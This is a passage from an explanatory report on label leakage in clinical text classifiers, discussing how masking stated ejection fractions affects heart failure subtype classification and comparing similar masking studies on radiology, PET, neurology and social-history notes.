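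For HFpEF, the boosting machine's phrases include "the weekend and", "multi-disciplinary consultation" and "at night sometimes". The HFpEF labels were fewer and less reliable, which makes good phrases harder to learn. A model that chooses between two classes also doesn't need them, because it can recognise signs of HFrEF and assign everything else to HFpEF. But it may then classify a patient with HFrEF as HFpEF if the doctor's letter contains neither the number nor a verbal judgement.

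These rankings cannot show whether a model would have preferred the ejection fraction itself, because Aug-Linear's phrases contain no digits.

The boosting machine's phrases show that the word *ejectiefractie* ("ejection fraction") survived the masking. Torri and colleagues got the best tuning result when they kept only three-word phrases that occurred at least 100 times. If the final model used that setting, "poor left ventricular function ejection fraction" appeared at least 100 times in the letters that supplied its phrases. Either the masking removed only the number, or it missed many mentions, for example because a word stood between the name and the number.

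### Whether a verbal judgement counts as narrative

A model that finds "poor left ventricular function" has done little inference, even though the phrase contains no number. Strictly speaking, the phrase belongs to the narrative because it is not a measurement, but the Amsterdam annotation guidelines list "poor LV function" as an explicit mention of the ejection fraction, together with "LVEF 19%".

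The distinction matters little for assembling a study group from finished letters. If the doctor wrote the judgement but omitted the number, a classifier that recognises the judgement is useful. A longer list of search phrases might work too, and would be easier to check. A classifier is more useful if it handles varied wording, or combines weak clues when the letter contains no judgement.

If doctors want a prediction because the echocardiogram is late, neither the number nor the verbal judgement is available yet, since both come from that scan. The history may include an older judgement, but the heart may have changed since. A model that has learned mostly from verbal judgements will have little information to use in these cases, even if it did well on finished letters with the numbers masked.

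The Amsterdam results do not show how well a model can do from indirect evidence alone. Aug-Linear's AUC of 0.81 at VUmc could depend heavily on phrases such as "moderate to poor". The AUC from structured data, which contains no such phrases, came within about 0.05 of that. This suggests that a model can achieve most of this performance from indirect evidence, at least on the silver labels. The gap was wider on the gold labels.

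Researchers could measure this by masking the verbal judgements as well and training another model. This would be harder than masking numbers, because words like "poor" and "moderate" also describe valves, kidneys and appetite. The program would have to mask them only near terms for the left ventricle or its pumping, and allow for abbreviations and spelling variants. It should also mask "good left ventricular function", since otherwise the absence of any judgement would point to HFrEF.

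### What survives when researchers remove race, sex or address

Studies that remove a patient's race or sex from a text measure how much of that information can still be inferred from the rest. The researchers hope that none can. Their results are also useful to developers of heart failure classifiers, who hope that the text left after masking still contains plenty of information about the class.

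Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, studied nursing notes on about 58,000 patients at a hospital in Boston and another in New York. They trained a simple classifier to predict race, then looked through its most predictive words for explicit mentions of race to remove. A developer could search for overlooked ways of stating an ejection fraction the same way. The researchers removed "Black", "White", "Caucasian", "African-American" and a few other terms, then trained new classifiers, which could still tell Black patients from White patients with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Removing the 25 most predictive remaining words for each race lowered the Boston figure only to 0.73.

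The words left after masking also ranged from close proxies for race to distant ones. The strongest sign of a Black patient in Boston was "Mongolian", probably from the old name of a birthmark that is more common in babies with darker skin. Other signs were diseases such as sickle cell anaemia and asthma. "Reddened" and "bruising" pointed to White patients, which Adam and colleagues find troubling because nurses should record these symptoms in everyone.

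Forty-two physicians who read ten of the redacted notes identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time. The model also did no better than chance on those ten, because Adam and colleagues had chosen four notes that it got right, four that it got wrong and two on which it was unsure. Their conclusion that models can detect race where experts cannot therefore rests on an uneven comparison.

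A further experiment shows that a model can use the remaining cues. Adam and colleagues assigned a fictional treatment to White patients more often than to equally eligible Black patients, and trained a model to recommend it from the redacted notes. A gap of 30 percentage points in the training data produced a gap of nearly 10 points in the recommendations.

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, took people's occupations from the first sentences of 397,340 online biographies, removed those sentences, and trained classifiers to predict the occupations from the remaining text. Accuracy stayed roughly the same when they also deleted first names and 11 words such as "she", "his" and "mr". In a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, a neural network could still guess gender correctly from the masked text 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

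One reason is that the list of deleted words was short. The most useful remaining words were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". An occupation classifier trained without the deleted words gave more weight to "women" than one trained with them, so masking the most obvious cues made the classifier rely more on one that remained.

Masking a longer list of words would help but could not remove everything. *TaCo* (2023), which uses the same biographies, reports that occupation alone predicts gender with at least 62% accuracy, because many occupations are mostly male or mostly female. (De-Arteaga and colleagues' balanced sample excludes this effect.) A classifier that gets every occupation right therefore has some information about gender, whatever words it used. The link is much closer for heart failure, because the ejection fraction defines the class. Any evidence that a patient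 has HFrEF is also evidence of a low ejection fraction, so masking all of it would leave the classifier no basis for identifying HFrEF.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, fine-tuned BERT to predict which part of New York a patient lived in, using 222,949 notes from a large hospital. The AUC was 0.83 on the original notes and 0.78 after a standard program had removed names, addresses and other identifying details, so the model kept about 86% of its advantage over chance. The diagnosis alone gave an AUC of 0.59, so most of the remaining information came from other parts of the text. Some of it may have been identifying details that the program missed.

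De-Arteaga and colleagues also examined what happens when words deleted from the training text reappear at testing, as they do with training-only masking. A network that had never trained on "she" gave the word more attention than a network that had, though they had expected it to ignore the word. They attribute this to word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words and are learned beforehand from a large body of text. Similar words get similar numbers, so a network that has learned to use "woman" may also respond to "she".

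An ejection fraction could have the same effect. MedRoBERTa.nl was pre-trained on hospital notes in which "LVEF 25%" probably often appeared next to "poor left ventricular function", so a model that learns to rely on the phrase might also respond to the number. But the results on whole letters suggest that it did so very little.

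## Masking experiments on other clinical texts

In Amsterdam, masking the ejection fraction made no visible difference to the performance of classifiers that read only the opening of each letter, probably because the number seldom appeared there. Other researchers have masked text that gave away the answer and was certainly in their classifiers' input, using surgical notes and reports of X-rays and other scans. Some of these classifiers performed almost as well after masking, while others scored well below what was possible from the masked text alone.

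### Disease names in chest X-ray reports

A doctor who orders a chest X-ray writes the indication, the reason for the scan, before anyone has seen the image. After viewing it, the radiologist writes the findings and a short conclusion called the impression. Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, compared how well these texts predict five conditions: fluid in the lungs, fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart, partly collapsed lung tissue, and consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces.

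The experiment used 15,000 examinations from a public collection, 1,349 of them for testing. The silver labels came from running CheXbert, a program that turns report text into a list of conditions, on the findings and impression sections. A classifier that receives those sections therefore has the source of its labels in its input, as does a heart failure classifier whose label came from the words "LVEF 25%".

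Shahid and Iqbal tried an exact mask, which removed the names of the five conditions, and an expanded mask, which also removed synonyms and descriptive phrases. They apparently trained and tested a separate classifier on each version of the text, which is the always-masked arrangement.

| Input and measure | No mask | Exact mask | Expanded mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings and impression, AUC | 0.979 | 0.974 | 0.973 |
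| Findings and impression, precision-recall area | 0.836 | 0.784 | 0.749 |
| Indication, AUC | 0.749 | 0.749 | 0.750 |
| Indication, precision-recall area | 0.223 | 0.215 | 0.212 |

The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls and recall rises. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.06 here for a random one, which is the average share of positive cases.

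Masking the findings and the impression barely lowered the AUC but reduced the precision-recall area by about a tenth. The two measures diverge because the conditions are rare. If 50 of 1,350 reports are positive and a classifier ranks 13 of the 1,300 negative reports above all of them, the AUC is still 0.99. That is because 99% of the negatives rank below every positive, but the precision-recall area is only about 0.60. Most of the negative reports probably describe a fairly normal chest, so a classifier can get a high AUC by recognising that something is wrong. It needs more detail to tell which of the five conditions is present, and the masks removed some of that detail.

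The expanded mask removed only slightly more text than the exact one, leaving an average of 38.91 words per report instead of 39.03. Shahid and Iqbal therefore attribute the remaining performance to the limits of these particular masks and do not take it as proof that no word list could do better. They point out that a report can also convey a condition through its location, severity, change over time or treatment.

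Masking the indication changed very little because only seven of the 1,349 test indications contained the target terms. The indication still predicted the labels better (AUC 0.75) than two X-ray images did (AUC 0.694), presumably because it mentions symptoms and earlier diagnoses. A hospital that wants a prediction before the radiologist has read the image should expect an AUC of about 0.75, rather than the 0.973 from masked reports, because even a thoroughly masked report contains what the radiologist saw.

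### Normal and abnormal X-rays

*CheXFuse* (Raju, Siddappa and colleagues, 2026) used masked reports as a stress test for a classifier that combines X-ray images with text. The classifier had the simpler task of telling normal examinations from abnormal ones. The labels came from subject headings attached to the reports in a public Indiana University collection, and the text input was the findings section. The dataset had 2,129 image-report pairs, 211 of them in the test set.

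The masking program always replaced stock phrases, such as "within normal limits" and "no pneumothorax", and the 60 short phrases most strongly associated with either class in the training reports. It replaced single keywords, such as "opacity" and "effusion", half the time.

A classifier that used only the text was right on 95.3% of the original reports and 94.9% of the masked ones, averaged over three training runs, a difference of less than one report in 211. Its recall for abnormal cases fell from 95.9% to 94.0%, or two of the 106 abnormal reports. Using only the image, accuracy was 70.5%. The full CheXFuse model uses both text and image, and masking lowered its accuracy from 95.7% to 95.6%.

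This was a mild test. If a report contains four of the keywords and the program masks each with a probability of one half, at least one stays unmasked 94% of the time. The text around the masked words also gives clues to the class. One normal report in the paper reads "The lungs are", followed by a placeholder, and continues in the same way for the heart and the skeleton. An abnormal one mentions something "diffuse right-sided" and something else "in the right base". Even a lay reader could guess which report is normal. The placeholders may be informative too, because the program chose many of the masked phrases for being typical of one class. A classifier trained on masked reports can learn that a report with a placeholder in every sentence is usually normal.

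### Wording that reveals a planned discharge

In *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) predicted whether patients would go home the day after planned spine surgery. They excluded notes written close to the discharge, but an earlier note can still mention that the surgeon expects to send the patient home. They looked for such wording in four steps:

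1. They fine-tuned a clinical BERT model on the notes as written.
2. They used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each token raises or lowers a prediction, to score the tokens in the training notes.
3. They masked a token if its score was in the top 1% and it was also on a prepared list of discharge-related words.
4. They trained a new model on the masked notes.

| Notes only | AUC | Precision | Recall | Brier score |
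|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Masked | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.07 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The new model predicted discharge less often but somewhat more reliably. This may explain part of the loss in recall, which a lower threshold might recover, but it would not explain the fall in AUC. An 11-point drop in recall amounts to only eight to ten patients, since there were 70 next-day discharges in the validation set and 88 in the test set. A model that used only structured data had an AUC of 0.95, higher than the models that used either version of the notes.

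Cho and colleagues also report a much larger effect. When they combined the masked notes with structured data, three of their four classifiers stopped predicting any next-day discharges. They attribute this to the masking, but the figures do not support a direct comparison. These three classifiers labeled every patient "not discharged" and were right 96% of the time, so 96% of the patients belonged to that class. In the comparison without this masking, only 78% did (243 of 313), so the two results seem to come from different sets of patients. The notes in that earlier comparison had also been altered, because a simpler program had already removed words such as "discharge" and "next day".

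The choice of notes may have left another clue to when patients went home. The researchers kept only notes from the day of surgery for patients who went home the next day. For the others, they dropped notes from the day before discharge onwards, so a patient who left on the fourth day could still have notes from the first and second. A mention of the second day after surgery would rule out a next-day discharge, and masking discharge-related words would not remove it.

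### Scores removed from scan reports

A doctor's numerical score resembles an ejection fraction more than a disease name does. After a PET scan for lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, doctors often give a Deauville score from 1 to 5, which compares the uptake of a radioactive sugar in the tumour with that in normal tissue. A score of 3, for example, means that uptake in the tumour is higher than in the central chest but no higher than in the liver. Huemann, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Domain-Adapted Large Language Models for Classifying Nuclear Medicine Reports*, collected 1,664 reports that stated a score, used the score as the label, deleted it from the text, and trained models to predict it from the remaining text.

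Their best model, a version of RoBERTa with extra pre-training on PET reports, predicted the exact score in 77.4% of cases. Always choosing the most common score would have been right 37% of the time. The researchers did not run the models on unmasked reports, but a program that copied the stated scores would have been right nearly every time, since the labels came from those scores.

A nuclear medicine physician was given 50 of the redacted reports and their images, and matched the original score in 66% of cases. The margin of error for such a small sample is about 13 percentage points, so the model's lead is uncertain. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.79 for the physician and 0.83 for the model, which suggests that most of the physician's errors were small. Some of the information in a Deauville score is evidently hard for anyone to recover from the report,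 because the original doctor had to choose between neighbouring categories and the choice is not always clear from the wording.

The models' input still included the impression, where a doctor may state the conclusion in words. Later work at the same university suggests that the impression was not essential. Tie, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models*, trained models to write the impression from the findings and some background information. The Deauville score in the best model's text matched the one in the original impression in 76.7% of 405 reports. However, the paper does not mention removing scores from the findings.

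Prostate radiologists did much better at a similar task. In *Assessing the performance of ChatGPT and Bard/Gemini against radiologists*, Lee, Kessler and colleagues (2024) took 100 prostate MRI reports and removed the clinical history, the conclusion and the PI-RADS category, which grades the suspicion of cancer from 1 to 5. Two radiologists recovered the category in 95% and 90% of cases, counting categories 1 and 2 as one. GPT-4o mini reached 83% and Gemini 1.5 79%, both without training examples and with a prompt that asked for little more than the category. The older GPT-3.5 and Bard each reached 67%. Always choosing the most common category would have been correct in 52% of cases.

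The radiologists probably lost so little, even though the mask covered more than in the PET study, because these reports followed a fixed structure, and a standard description of each lesion largely determines its category. The language models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores do not measure what current models could do. According to *GPT-4, Google Gemini Fall Short in Breast Imaging Classification*, a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, models of that generation also did worse than radiologists at assigning BI-RADS categories, the breast imaging equivalent, from the findings alone.

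### Notes that never stated the score

Some notes don't state the score, so researchers can test a classifier on them without editing anything. Neurologists score disability in multiple sclerosis from 0 to 10, mostly in half-point steps, and usually write the score in their notes. In *Multiple Sclerosis Severity Classification From Clinical Text*, D'Costa, Denkovski and colleagues (2020) trained a BERT-based classifier on notes that a research assistant had labelled by hand, using chunking so that it could process whole notes. It predicted the correct score for 94.2% of the notes in the test set.

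They then divided the test notes by whether a keyword search could find the grade. The classifier was right on 98.6% of the notes where the search found it, but on only 61.3% of the other notes, which made up 12% of the test set (about 570 notes). This gap was hard to see in the overall accuracy because so few notes lacked a recognisable grade. If half the notes had lacked one, the classifier's overall accuracy would have been about 80%.

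The gap is an imperfect measure of how much the classifier relied on stated grades. A keyword search can miss a grade written unusually, such as in Roman numerals. Notes without a grade may also be less informative, and D'Costa and colleagues suspect that some only report no change since the last visit. Even so, the classifier did far better on these notes than the next best model, which was right 40.5% of the time, so it had learned something from the narrative.

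The classifier might have learned more from masked notes, since nearly nine in ten training notes probably stated the grade. The researchers did not try masking, but they trained the same kind of classifier to predict eight subscores, for functions such as vision and walking, that notes seldom state. It was right 87.5% of the time on average, compared with 57.4% for a keyword search. The subscores are easier to guess because they have fewer levels, but the result shows that the classifier could learn from descriptions when the training notes seldom stated the score.

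### Alcohol, smoking and drug use

A cue can also lead a model to the wrong answer. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave language models the social history from hospital notes and asked whether each patient currently used drugs, had used them in the past, or had no known drug use. Among patients with no known drug use, Llama-3.1-70B, with no examples in its prompt, wrongly reported drug use for 66.2% of those who drank or had drunk alcohol and 28.8% of the rest.

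Deleting the mentions of alcohol at test time lowered the first false positive rate to 55.2%, which is consistent with a drop from 96 to 80 false positives in a group of 145 notes. The rate in the other notes also fell, to 25.2%, so the gap between the groups narrowed only from 37 points to 30. The mentions therefore caused some of the errors, but most of the gap remained without them. Some of the remaining gap may come from mentions of smoking, which were also associated with more false positives. Notes on patients who drink may also be less explicit about drugs.

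Deletion sometimes made predictions worse. With three examples in the prompt, removing mentions of alcohol raised the false positive rate among patients without known alcohol use from 11.7% to 16.2%, probably because statements that a patient does not drink had helped the model answer correctly.

Better instructions reduced the errors more than deletion did. With three examples and a request to reason step by step, the false positive rate for patients who drank fell to 33.8%. Fine-tuning a smaller Llama model on similar notes lowered its rate from 73.1% to 32.4%, and then deleting the mentions of alcohol lowered it to 26.9%. But Sakib and colleagues report only false positives. A model that always answered "none" would produce no false positives, so their figures do not show whether any of these measures made the models miss real drug use.

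Alcohol use is at most weak evidence of drug use, and the task was to report what the note states about drugs. Masking mentions of alcohol can therefore improve accuracy on ordinary notes. A stated ejection fraction is usually correct, so masking it is more likely to lower accuracy on ordinary letters.

### Where masking cost much and where it cost little

The studies use different measures, but we can roughly compare them by how much of a classifier's advantage over guessing remained without the stated score or grade. For the Deauville and PI-RADS scores, we start from the 100% that a program would get by copying the score. For the disability grades, we compare notes with and without a recognisable grade, and we use the share of the most common grade in the whole test set as the value for guessing.

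| Study | Measure | With the giveaway | Without it | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raju and colleagues, text only | Accuracy | 95.3% | 94.9% | 99% |
| Shahid and Iqbal, expanded mask | AUC | 0.979 | 0.973 | 99% |
| Shahid and Iqbal, expanded mask | Precision-recall area | 0.836 | 0.749 | 89% |
| Cho and colleagues, notes only | AUC | 0.88 | 0.85 | 92% |
| Lee and colleagues, two radiologists | Accuracy | 100% | 95% and 90% | 90% and 79% |
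| Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | Accuracy | 100% | 83% | 65% |
| Huemann and colleagues, best model | Accuracy | 100% | 77.4% | 64% |
| D'Costa and colleagues | Accuracy | 98.6% | 61.3% | about 53% |

Masking reduced performance least when the task was coarse. The narrative of an X-ray report nearly always shows whether the chest is normal, but the narrative of a neurology note may fit a disability grade of 3 as well as 3.5. Sorting heart failure into two classes is also a coarse task, especially if researchers exclude patients near the threshold, as they did in Amsterdam. This suggests that a good description of the heart could provide most of the information that the masked number would have provided.

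The effect of masking also depends on the kind of text. Nearly every sentence in an X-ray report describes the image, so masking some words leaves many others that convey the same information. A discharge letter covers the whole admission and may mention how well the heart pumps only once or twice, so masking could remove most of the direct evidence.

Some losses from masking look larger because the labels differ. When the label is the masked score, a model that copies it from the unmasked text is always right. After masking, the original doctor's borderline choices become errors for the model. In the Indiana collection, the labels are subject headings that record only a broad judgement, which the rest of the report usually supports.

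The studies also differed widely in how thoroughly they masked the text. Huemann and colleagues and Lee and colleagues tried to remove every statement of the score. Raju and colleagues left about half of the single keywords in place, and Cho and colleagues masked only influential words from a prepared list. The small losses in performance that Raju and Cho found are therefore lower limits on how much the giveaway words contributed.

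Finally, the multiple sclerosis classifier was trained on notes that mostly stated the grade, whereas the X-ray and discharge classifiers were trained on masked text. Its larger loss may partly reflect a learned reliance on the stated grade, which retraining on masked notes could have reduced. Because the studies differ in all these respects at once, the table cannot show how much each difference contributed. The multiple sclerosis notes are still the closest match to heart failure letters, since they are long documents that usually state a number.

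## When a model should use the stated value

A cardiologist who reads "LVEF 25%" in Mr V.'s letter would use the number rather than reason from his swollen legs. A model that relies on the number uses the same evidence as an expert, and masking removes that evidence. But a search program can handle the letters that state the value, and a model that has only learned to find the number is useless for the rest.

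Torri and colleagues describe their model as one for letters that don't mention an LVEF value, and contrast it with earlier programs that only extract the number. But they kept the values in their test letters to make the test realistic.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different letters and different uses. A researcher assembling a study group from finished letters can use the stated value, but a doctor who wants a prediction before the echocardiogram doesn't have it yet. A hospital might also want to check its records for mistakes by finding letters whose stated value doesn't fit the rest of the text. This requires a model that is never given the value, because the predictions of a model that relied on it would nearly always match it.

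*A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) takes a similar view of leakage, arguing that the usual advice never to use information from the future is too simple. Whether an input is legitimate depends on the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions (roughly, when the model makes them, from what standpoint and for which patients).

If the prediction has to come before the scan, all of the scan's findings need to be removed, not just the number. Chang and colleagues wanted a model for the early part of an admission, so they removed everything that came from a heart ultrasound, including findings repeated in nursing reports and discharge summaries. On 513 test patients, the AUC was 0.78 from text, 0.55 from laboratory results and 0.80 from both. These figures are averages over three classes, and the AUC was 0.86 for HFrEF but only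 0.70 for the middle ejection-fraction class.

Halpern and colleagues handled timing differently, by saving each emergency record as it stood at seven points in the visit and training a separate classifier for each point. For pneumonia, the AUC rose from 0.90 at triage to 0.97 at the end of the visit. A heart failure project could likewise train on notes written up to the evening of arrival. Those notes would contain neither the new ejection fraction nor the drugs doctors chose because of it, so the developer would not have to find and mask them.

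### Programs that extract the ejection fraction

When a note states the value, the task is largely extraction, and programs have done that well for years, at least in echocardiography reports. *Extraction of Ejection Fraction from Echocardiography Notes* (Wagholikar, Fischer and colleagues, 2018) reviews the early ones. A 2005 system looked for ten medical concepts in these reports, with 99% precision but 78% recall. In 2011, a program for the US Department of Veterans Affairs used search patterns to sort reports by whether the ejection fraction was above or below 40%, and was right 99.8% of the time.

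Their own program worked through 46,634 reports from a Boston hospital group. It first looked for a table containing the ejection fraction, which it found in 74% of reports, then for a number or range in the section on the left ventricle, and finally for a verbal description. Of the reports in which it looked for a value, 85% gave a single number, 9% a range and 6% only words. The researchers checked 339 reports by hand and found no errors. However, the program had placed only 50 of those above 40%, so up to about 6% of that much larger group could still have been wrong.

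Language models now do the same job with less manual work. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Converting unstructured cardiac catheterization and echocardiography reports into structured data*, fine-tuned two models to answer questions such as "What is the ejection fraction?" by marking the passage that contains the answer. On 300 test reports, a clinical version of BERT extracted 279 values that matched the cardiologist's exactly. It missed one, got one wrong and reported one that the cardiologist had not recorded, for an accuracy of 98.9%. Performance across all the measurements levelled off at about 1,000 training reports.

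van der Loo, van der Valk and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for structured cardiovascular data extraction*, worked with Dutch reports from Leiden and extracted the grade of left ventricular function, from normal to severely reduced. GPT-4o made no errors on the test set, and a smaller model on a local computing cluster was right 98.4% of the time. Verbal judgements are therefore about as easy to extract as numbers when they appear in a report devoted to the heart.

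Extracting the value from other hospital documents is harder. In *Extraction of left ventricular ejection fraction information*, Kim, Garvin and colleagues (2017) found that highly structured reports needed less training data, while adding the predictions of existing programs helped with notes that were worded more freely. *Use of electronic health record data mining for heart failure subtyping* describes a program that searched the general hospital records of 43,405 people in Finland. The value it found fell in the correct range for the patient's type of heart failure in 86% of cases, well below the results for echocardiography reports. An echocardiography report usually describes one scan, but a patient's record can mention many, and the program has to find the relevant one.

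### The Yale model

*Automated Identification of Heart Failure with Reduced Ejection Fraction* (HFrEF) (Nargesi, Adejumo and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known classifier that leaves the value in place. The Yale team needed a list of HFrEF patients to measure whether hospitals give them the recommended drugs. They used 13,251 discharge summaries from 5,392 patients and labeled them from echocardiograms done before or during the admission. An ejection fraction below 40% counted as HFrEF, and everything else as not HFrEF.

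Their model is a Longformer, a relative of BERT in which each token attends mainly to its neighbours. This keeps the computation manageable for long texts, so the model can accept 4,096 tokens instead of BERT's 512. Half the summaries in the test set had more than about 3,200 words, so a 512-token model would have processed only the beginning of most summaries.

| Test notes | Source of the label | Notes | AUC | Recall |
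|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale, held out | Echocardiogram | 3,976 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Northwestern Medicine, Illinois | Echocardiogram | 19,242 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Yale's community hospitals | Cardiologist | 139 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| MIMIC-III, intensive care in Boston | Cardiologist | 146 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

The model's ranking transferred well to other hospitals, but its threshold did not transfer as well. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the model missed nearly a quarter of the HFrEF patients in the two smallest sets.

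Nargesi and colleagues tested the model with some of the stated values removed. Yale's summaries often include the echocardiography report, but other hospitals' may not, so the team used a second program to find and blank out those sections in the test notes. The AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.94 and recall fell from 0.89 to 0.86. The share of patients without HFrEF who were wrongly flagged as having it rose from 6% to 11%.

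This small loss doesn't show that the model works without the value. The program blanked only the echocardiography sections, so an "EF 25%" in the history or the account of the hospital stay remained. It also altered only the test notes, so it's unclear how much of the loss came from unfamiliar text. When the researchers used LIME, a method that alters the text and records how the prediction changes, the influential words included "severe", "dobutamine" (a drug that strengthens the heartbeat) and "HFrEF" itself, which reveals the answer as surely as the number does.

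Nargesi and colleagues also did not compare their model with a program that simply extracts the ejection fraction, so the study doesn't show whether the model was needed. The model easily beat diagnosis codes, with an AUC of 0.91 for its yes-or-no answers against 0.61 for the codes. But extraction might have performed nearly as well as the model, since such programs do well on echocardiography reports and many of the summaries contained an ejection fraction.

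### Using the value where there is one

A developer can use both the value and the narrative, as the final program of Halpern and colleagues does. It gives a score of 1 to any record that contains an anchor and scores the rest with the classifier trained with the anchors removed.

For heart failure letters, the rule would assign HFrEF to a low stated value and HFpEF to a high one, and pass the remaining letters to a model trained on masked text. In the invented hospital where 60% of letters state the value, this gives an accuracy of

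0.60 × 98% + 0.40 × 80% = 90.8%,

compared with 84.8% for the lookup model and about 80% for the narrative model. The design also spares the narrative model from having to interpret numbers that it never saw in training.

One correction is easy to overlook. The narrative model learned from all the letters, but the program uses it only on letters that lack a value, and the lack of a value can itself be evidence. Suppose 70% of HFrEF letters and 50% of HFpEF letters state the value, whatever else they contain. Then 30% and 50% lack it, and

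odds of HFrEF, given no value = odds from the narrative × 0.30 / 0.50.

If a letter's narrative makes HFrEF 80% likely, the odds of HFrEF are 4 to 1. The missing value lowers them to 2.4 to 1, a probability of 71%. This correction doesn't change the ranking among letters that lack the value, so it matters only if someone needs the probabilities or a threshold.

The combined design is only as good as the rule. If the extracted value were right in 86% of letters, as in Finland, overall accuracy in the example would be 83.6% and most of the gain would be gone. (The Finnish program had more than two classes to tell apart, so the comparison is a harsh one.)

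### Old, conflicting and copied values

A discharge letter may state several ejection fractions, and researchers choose among them differently. Suppose a patient's ejection fraction is 52% on admission, 30% after a heart attack on the ward, and 45% before going home. Chang and colleagues take the first value recorded during the stay, which gives HFpEF. Torri and colleagues, when they label from echocardiograms, assign HFrEF if any scan from 90 days before admission to 90 days after discharge is below 40%, which the 30% scan satisfies. Wagholikar and colleagues use the most recent report, which gives the middle class of the older scheme. All three rules are reasonable, because the first suits a prediction made on arrival, the second finds everyone whose heart has recently been weak, and the third describes the patient's current state.

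Even a single ejection fraction range can be ambiguous. Torri and colleagues counted "38–45%" as HFrEF, but Wagholikar and colleagues would take the average, 41.5%, and class the ejection fraction as not reduced. *Prognostic Value of Different Iron Status Definitions in Congestive Heart Failure*, which used a language model to extract the values, takes the more abnormal end of the range.

Patients whose hearts have recovered are the most difficult case, because the stated value can be both correct and misleading. If Mr V.'s ejection fraction rises to 55% after a year of treatment, a rule that reads his next letter will assign HFpEF. His old heart attack and his drugs still point to HFrEF, and doctors usually continue those drugs after recovery. The narrative model's answer, HFrEF, would be more useful for a programme that checks prescriptions. For a study of patients whose hearts have always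 pumped normally, both answers are wrong, and the researchers need a separate class for improved ejection fraction. Nargesi and colleagues list recovered ejection fraction among the descriptions that make keyword searches unreliable.

Copying text from earlier notes repeats old values in new ones. According to *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, templates and copy-and-paste have filled electronic notes with redundant information. An "LVEF 25%" from 2019 may therefore appear in five later letters without its date. Those five mentions are no stronger evidence than one, but a program that counts mentions, or a researcher who looks for agreement between letters, would treat them as confirmation.

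A score of 1 leaves no room for any of this. Suppose the stated value points to the right class 97% of the time, in both classes, and that its errors are unrelated to the rest of the letter. A letter states a low value, but its narrative makes HFrEF only 5% likely. The odds are then

(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.97 / 0.03) = 1.7,

or a probability of 63%. The rule would report certainty where the evidence is close to even. A safer program would extract every value with its date, prefer those from the current admission, and send a letter to a person when the value and the narrative model strongly disagree. This works only if the narrative model was trained on masked text, since otherwise it would tend to repeat the stated value.

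### Letters that never stated a value

A letter with the ejection fraction masked differs from one that never included it, because doctors leave the value out for a reason. They may not have ordered a scan, the result may be at another hospital, or the patient may have come in for something else, with heart failure only a secondary diagnosis. A geriatrician may also see less need to quote the number than a cardiologist.

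Of the 300 hand-labelled patients in Amsterdam, 104 had a silver label, meaning that the labelling program had found a usable code, scan or phrase. The expert could not settle the class of 24 of those 104 (23%), compared with 107 of the 196 without a silver label (55%), a difference too large to be chance. The mix of classes may differ too. Among the patients the expert could classify, 15 of the 89 without a silver label had HFpEF (17%), compared with 6 of the 80 with one (8%), though this difference could be due to chance. For many patients without a silver label, the record may not contain enough evidence to settle the class, but a model that must choose between two classes will still give an answer.

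A masked letter also keeps traces of the measurement in the choice of drugs and the description of the heart. Those clues would be weaker or missing if nobody had measured the ejection fraction, so a test on masked letters will tend to overestimate how well the model does for unmeasured patients. The test can also underestimate how well the model does on letters that never gave the number. A doctor who writes "poor left ventricular function" may see no need to add the number, and one who gives the number may leave out the description. Masking the number then removes the only direct evidence from the second doctor's letter, while the first doctor's letter still has the description.

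Neither the Yale study nor that of Chang and colleagues measured performance on patients without a value. Nargesi and colleagues included only patients who had had an echocardiogram. Chang and colleagues excluded 247 of their 1,954 patients because they could find no ejection fraction with which to label them. Gaps in the record may also be more common in some groups of patients than in others. *Artificial intelligence methods to detect heart failure with preserved ejection fraction* (2025) notes that many patients who meet the criteria for HFpEF have no documented diagnosis, particularly in non-White populations. This finding concerns diagnoses rather than stated values, but missing scans could have similar causes.

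Weighting the test letters can correct for differences that the hospital has recorded. Suppose a model is right on 85% of masked cardiology letters and 65% of masked geriatric ones. If 80% of the masked test letters come from cardiology, its accuracy is 81%. If cardiology writes only 30% of the letters that never had a value, the figure to expect there is

0.30 × 85% + 0.70 × 65% = 71%.

This assumes that masked and naturally incomplete letters from the same ward are equally hard, which the Amsterdam figures give reason to doubt.

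A direct test needs letters that never stated a value, with labels from another source. Some patients have their first scan shortly after discharge, and that scan can supply the label. The echocardiography labels in Amsterdam already use scans done up to 90 days after discharge, so the hospital may have such letters. These letters would not represent all patients, because doctors decide who gets a scan. The label might also not match the patient's condition at discharge, because a heart can change in three months.

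## How to check what a classifier reads

A good test score doesn't show whether a heart failure classifier relies on the stated ejection fraction or on the narrative. Seven checks can help, starting with simple counts and ending with a new training run and labels from another hospital. Any one of them can mislead on its own. Tools that highlight influential words and a language model's written reasoning are weaker evidence, but both can suggest what to test.

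### 1. Count the values that reach the model

The count has to use the text the model receives. The developer tokenizes each letter, cuts it exactly as the classifier's program does, turns the remaining tokens back into text and searches that text for ejection fractions. Mr V.'s value is the 39th word of a short letter, so any model would receive it. A model limited to 512 tokens probably wouldn't receive the value from a real letter with two pages of history before the heart ultrasound.

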